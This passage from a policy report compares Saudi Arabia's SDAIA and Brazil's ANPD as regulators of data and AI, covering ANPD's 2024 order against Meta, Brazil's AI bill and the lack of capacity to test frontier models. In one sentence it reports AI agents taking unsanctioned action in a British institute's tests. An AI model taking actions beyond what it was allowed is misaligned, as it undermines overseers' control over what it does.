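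*Saudi Arabia's New Digital Economy* (2026), a paper by the consultancy DGA Group, describes SDAIA as the kingdom's most important regulator for data and AI. Other regulators also have a role. The National Cybersecurity Authority protects networks, the central bank supervises banks, and a separate commission regulates telecommunications and cloud services. A hospital that buys an AI system may have to follow the rules of several regulators.

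The law lets SDAIA's president appoint the committees that decide on fines, though a company can appeal to a court. The fines apply to private parties, while a public body that breaks the law is supposed to discipline the employees responsible. SDAIA therefore has little power to punish a ministry, and no outside authority supervises how SDAIA handles personal data in its own systems.

When the government passed the law, it put SDAIA in charge of supervision for two years and said it would then consider moving the task to the National Data Management Office. That would have changed very little, because the office is part of SDAIA. The rules are still developing, and SDAIA was working on a further framework in December, according to Arab News' *AI watchdog building a national framework to protect personal data* (2026).

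### How two ministries share accident records

If the Saudi health ministry wanted to know where new ambulance stations would save the most lives, it would need the interior ministry's records of traffic accidents.

The interior ministry first has to classify the records as top secret, secret, restricted or public under the National Data Management Office's rules. Its staff choose the level based on how much harm a disclosure would do to the national interest, the work of public bodies, individuals or the environment. Data that could severely harm the national interest would be top secret, while data that could do no harm should normally be public. The ministry could probably publish the number of accidents on each road, but a file with drivers' names and injuries would be at least restricted. If the ministry combines the two, the whole dataset takes the higher level.

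The health ministry then submits a request that states its purpose. The interior ministry checks whether the purpose is lawful and whether less data would be enough. The place and time of each accident and the severity of the injuries may well be enough without names. The two ministries sign an agreement on who may use the records, how to protect them and when to delete them. SDAIA's Data Governance Platform offers a service for approving the method of sharing.

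This procedure prevents long disputes over data sharing, because Saudi ministries use the same labels for sensitive data and have one authority to ask. In many other countries, each ministry has its own lawyers and labels, so two ministries can argue for months about whether they may share a file.

But SDAIA has an interest at almost every step. It wrote the classification rules, can approve the method, and may run the system that carries the records. If the names leaked, SDAIA would also investigate, and an investigator who found a fault in its own software would have to report it to the people who built it.

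### Guidance on AI risks, but no sign of a safety institute

In July 2026 SDAIA launched a national framework for managing AI risks. It gives ministries and companies a common method for identifying, assessing, treating and monitoring risks, according to Arab News' *Kingdom launches framework for responsible AI adoption* (2026). The news site Akhbaar24 describes it as guidance, with seven principles and a worked example.

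An SDAIA adviser, Abdulrahman al-Habib, said in September that Saudi Arabia had developed more than 12 tools for governing AI. In Al-Eqtisadiah's *السعودية تطور أكثر من 12 أداة للحوكمة وتنظيم الذكاء الاصطناعي* (2026), he also argues that humans are more dangerous than AI because they build it and decide how to use it. This view is a reasonable starting point for a hospital choosing software, but it is less helpful with AI agents that do things nobody asked for, like those that took unsanctioned action during the British institute's tests.

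Saudi Arabia does not appear to have an AI safety institute, and SDAIA has no publicly known programme for testing frontier models for dangerous capabilities. The nearest thing is the UNESCO-sponsored International Center for AI Research and Ethics in Riyadh. The cabinet approved its statute in August 2026, and SDAIA's president said the authority was working closely with the centre, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Saudi Cabinet Establishes Legal Framework for the International Center for AI Research* (2026). The centre could take on testing later, but testing whether a model can attack a network requires different staff and equipment from ethics research.

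SDAIA has some of the necessary skills. Its engineers have trained an Arabic language model, ALLaM, and know how to measure what such a model can do, though some of that expertise may have moved to Humain along with the model. An SDAIA researcher also sat on the panel of government representatives that advised on the International AI Safety Report of January 2025. SDAIA reports directly to the prime minister, so if it had staff assigned to look for dangers, it could warn the top of government as quickly as the British institute can.

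### Brazil turns its data authority into an agency

Brazil's data protection authority, ANPD, started work in 2020 as part of the president's office, a weak position for a body that has to apply the law to the government as well as to companies. It became a separate public body in 2022. In September 2025 President Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva made it a regulatory agency by provisional measure, which takes effect at once but lapses unless Congress approves it.

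ANPD kept its initials, but the A now stands for *Agência* instead of *Autoridade*. The new name appears on documents such as *Balanço da Agenda Regulatória 2025–2026* (Machado and Vieira, 2026), a progress report on the agency's rule-making. More importantly, Brazilian regulatory agencies have financial and decision-making autonomy, and no minister can overrule them in an individual case. ANPD's directors serve fixed terms. The provisional measure also created 200 posts for specialists.

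ANPD can order an organisation to stop using personal data and can fine a company up to 2 per cent of its revenue in Brazil, capped at 50 million reais (about $9 million) per violation. On the day ANPD became an agency, Lula also signed a law on protecting children online. ANPD now has to enforce that law, so the extra staff will have plenty of work even if Congress never passes the AI bill.

### The order against Meta

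ANPD's best-known AI case began on 26 June 2024, when a new privacy policy took effect at Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram. The policy allowed Meta to train generative AI on people's public posts, including photos and captions. Facebook alone had about 102 million active users in Brazil.

On 2 July ANPD ordered Meta to suspend this use of Brazilians' data immediately. It gave four reasons:

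- Meta relied on its "legitimate interest" in the data. Brazilian law does not accept this as a basis for using sensitive data, and a public photo can easily reveal someone's religion or state of health.
- Meta had not explained the change clearly enough.
- People who wanted to object had to get past unjustified obstacles.
- Meta would also be using the data of children and teenagers without adequate protection.

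The first reason matters most for other developers. A person who posted holiday pictures for friends ten years ago had no reason to expect that a company would train a model on those pictures. ANPD acted because some harm would be hard to undo, since a company cannot simply remove a photo from a trained model. It did not have to prove that the model had harmed anyone.

ANPD set a fine of 50,000 reais (about $9,000) for each day Meta failed to comply. A year of fines would have totaled a little over $3 million, which is trivial for a company of Meta's size. Even so, Meta called the decision a step backwards for innovation, and in mid-July it switched off its generative AI features in Brazil while it talked to ANPD.

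The two sides reached a settlement within two months. On 30 August ANPD lifted the suspension after Meta promised to notify users by email and in its apps, and to provide a simpler objection form that people without an account could also use. Meta had to wait 30 days after sending the notices before it started training, and leave out the accounts of under-18s until ANPD made a final decision.

Like South Korea's data protection commission in the DeepSeek case, ANPD quickly changed a large foreign company's behaviour without collecting a fine. Meta wanted to keep offering its products in Brazil, so the risk of losing that market probably mattered more than the penalty. But Meta could still train on most adults' posts unless those adults objected. The case also did not cover what Meta's models can do once trained.

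### A bill that has waited two years in the Chamber

Brazil's general AI bill, PL 2338/2023, dates from May 2023. It would sort AI systems by risk, ban some uses, place extra duties on high-risk systems and set rules on copyright. The Senate approved a revised text in December 2024 and sent it to the Chamber of Deputies (Senado Federal, *Projeto de Lei n° 2338, de 2023*).

A special committee of the Chamber then held 12 public hearings between May and September 2025, according to Data Privacy Brasil (2025), a research organisation. A vote seemed close in June 2026, but the Speaker, Hugo Motta, ruled it out for that week. The rapporteur, Aguinaldo Ribeiro, had not finished his report, and Motta wanted an agreement with the Senate first, according to *Motta adia votação da regulamentação da IA e aguarda acordo com Senado* (Lins, 2026). An agreement is useful because the Senate must consider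 any changes the Chamber makes.

In July the Chamber postponed the vote until after the October elections. Startupi's *Congresso adia fechamento do Marco Legal e IA habitará no limbo legal* (2026) describes the resulting uncertainty for companies. By the start of October, deputies had attached 37 other proposals to the bill, according to Senado Notícias' *Descartada em encontro de EUA e China, regulação da IA é analisada* (2026).

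The elections did not end the delay. In *Após agro, Bíblia e bala, Congresso ganha a bancada das big techs* (2026), the columnist Matheus Leitão blames a group of deputies close to the large technology companies. He says they plan to postpone the vote for as long as possible and then leave the difficult subjects to later regulation. Motta's explanation is more ordinary, but both could be right, since an unfinished report gives opponents more time.

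### The system of regulators

The bill would create a National System for AI Regulation and Governance (SIA). In the Senate's version, existing regulators would keep the main role in their own sectors, and ANPD would coordinate them. According to the news outlet Brasil de Fato, a regulator with "residual" powers would cover any activity that has no regulator of its own.

Lula's government proposed a more detailed version in a companion bill, PL 6237/2025, which it sent to the Chamber on 8 December 2025. Digital Policy Alert's *Law establishing the National System for the Development, Regulation, and Governance* summarises it in English. One reason for a separate bill is that, under Brazil's constitution, only the president may propose laws that create federal bodies. Otherwise, a company could challenge the new system in court because a senator had proposed it.

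The text, reproduced by Marques Junior (2025), in *Indicação nº 121/2025*, divides the work as follows:

| Body | Members | Role |
|---|---|---|
| Brazilian Council for AI (CBIA) | Heads of up to five ministries and of ANPD | Sets AI policy and approves guidelines for the regulators |
| ANPD | Its own directors and staff | Writes general binding rules and regulates activities that have no sector regulator |
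| Sector regulators | Named by the government, for example for banking or medicines | Write and enforce specific rules in their own fields |
| Committee on AI Regulation and Innovation | Civil society, business and people affected by AI | Advises |
| Committee of AI Experts and Scientists | Specialists independent of the regulated industries | Advises |

If a bank used AI to decide who gets a loan, ANPD's general rules would specify what the system's impact assessment must contain and how to report a serious incident. The banking regulator would check the system and could order an audit. If the case also raised questions about personal data, the two authorities could investigate together.

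Software that sorts job applications has no obvious sector regulator, so ANPD would write the specific rules, investigate complaints and punish violations itself. It could also add a new use of AI to the high-risk list after studying the effects and consulting the public.

ANPD's powers over government are weaker. It could ask a ministry that uses a high-risk system what data the system was trained on, and then make recommendations. The ministry would not have to accept them, although ANPD could still give it orders under the data protection law.

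#### A council above the regulator

The council is the biggest difference between the two versions. The Senate's bill makes ANPD the competent authority. CGI.br, the committee that coordinates Brazil's internet policy, points out in a technical note that the government's bill gives ANPD similar tasks but makes the council the highest authority.

A council of ministers could settle disputes that ANPD cannot, such as one between the health and justice ministries over software for prison hospitals. It could also require ANPD or a sector regulator to consider updating the high-risk list. It would have to consult the other bodies in the system before approving guidelines, but would not have to follow their advice.

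This could weaken ANPD's new independence. The head of ANPD would be the only regulator on the council, alongside up to five ministers, and the council's aims include economic development and "digital sovereignty" as well as rights. The council would approve guidelines that ANPD would have to carry out. A minister could not tell ANPD to drop a case against a Brazilian developer, but a guideline that favoured national AI companies might make such a case harder to bring. Congress could reduce this risk by limiting the guidelines to general policy and requiring the council to publish ANPD's objections.

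Business groups have also sought a role in the system. Senator Laércio Oliveira proposed giving employers' confederations three seats, according to the rapporteur's report published by the Senado Federal. The government's version puts business on an advisory committee, where it can argue its case but not vote on the rules.

### One authority, or first among several

The practical case for using a data authority is that it already exists. ANPD has investigators, legal powers and experience with large technology companies, and it stopped Meta less than a week after the company's new policy took effect. A new AI regulator would need a law, a budget and several years of recruitment before it could do the same.

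In *PL 2338* (2024), its comments on the bill, ANPD made the broader argument that it is used to working across the whole economy because data protection is a right that matters in both the public and the private sector. A banking or health regulator rarely has to think about how its rules affect schools. Experience across sectors is a good qualification for a coordinator, whose main task is to notice when two regulators give the same company contradictory instructions.

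SDAIA also has an advantage because it both writes the rules and runs the systems. If it decides that ministries must record every use of a sensitive file, it can build that logging into the government's platform. ANPD would have to issue a rule, wait for hundreds of public bodies to follow it and then check which ones had not complied.

One objection to SDAIA's role is that its duties conflict, since it has targets for the growth of AI but must also restrain uses of data that help AI grow. Singapore has a similar problem on a smaller scale. Its data protection commission belongs to an agency that subsidises AI products, but that agency does not run the government's databases.

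Splitting SDAIA into separate authorities for policy, technology and data protection would make ordinary problems easier to report. An investigator in a separate office, whose career did not depend on the success of a government app, would find it easier to report that the app was leaking addresses. Defenders of the Saudi model could reply that the new authorities would all still answer to the crown prince. That objection is convincing for major political decisions, which no official is likely to block.

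Brazil's bill avoids most of this conflict because ANPD neither sells nor promotes AI. But it makes coordination slower, because several regulators would have to agree on who handles a product that fits none of their categories neatly, such as a chatbot that gives both medical and financial advice. The government's text lets ANPD sign agreements with the other regulators to settle such questions in advance.

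### What a data authority knows about dangerous models

Opponents of a leading role for ANPD mainly question its expertise. According to slides on the website of the Câmara dos Deputados, the lower house of Congress, ANPD knows about personal data, but most uses of AI involve none. Under the slides' proposal, the members of SIA would elect a coordinator from among themselves every two years.

A rotating coordinator would stop one regulator from dominating the rest. But each new coordinator would have to learn the job, and a company in a long dispute could wait for the next coordinator. The concern about expertise is also less serious than it looks for factories and farms, because sector regulators would do most of the checking there, and a coordinator can set the format of incident reports without understanding the machinery.

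The problem is much more serious for frontier models. A general-purpose model has no sector regulator, so under the government's bill ANPD would be responsible for it. The agency would be able to order audits of high-risk systems and designate general-purpose models on the market as having "material relevance". One criterion for classifying a use as high-risk is the danger of systemic damage to cybersecurity. Applying it to a new model requires assessing how well the model can break into a network, which is very different from checking a privacy policy.

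ANPD could accredit institutions to examine data for audits and research, and the expert committee could advise it on what to look for. The bill also allows, but does not require, federal bodies to support infrastructure for evaluating the safety of AI models. A committee of scientists that meets occasionally cannot replace a permanent team of testers, and neither the council nor the advisory committees would be responsible for the work of an AI safety institute.

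Brazil could fill this gap without changing who leads. As in Singapore, a public university could host a small institute, which would test models for ANPD under a written agreement. ANPD would supply the legal power to demand documents, which most institutes lack, and the university would supply people who know how to test models. The agreement would have to cover confidentiality. The institute would need its own budget, because ANPD might otherwise spend the money on the many privacy complaints it handles every week.

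Leaving AI to a data authority can also distort priorities. In the case of the chatbot that leaks diagnoses and helps people attack hospital networks, both countries would respond quickly to the leak. In Saudi Arabia, SDAIA could investigate and fine the company, while the National Cybersecurity Authority could help hospitals protect themselves. In Brazil, ANPD could order the company to stop using the data, as it did with Meta.

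The chatbot's help with cyberattacks would be harder to deal with. SDAIA could raise it with the prime minister, who could certainly get the chatbot blocked, but SDAIA seems to have no team that would discover the fault. ANPD currently has no authority over faults that don't involve personal data. The bill would give it that authority, and the company could then expect its first questions about cyberattacks to come from an agency whose experience is mainly in privacy.
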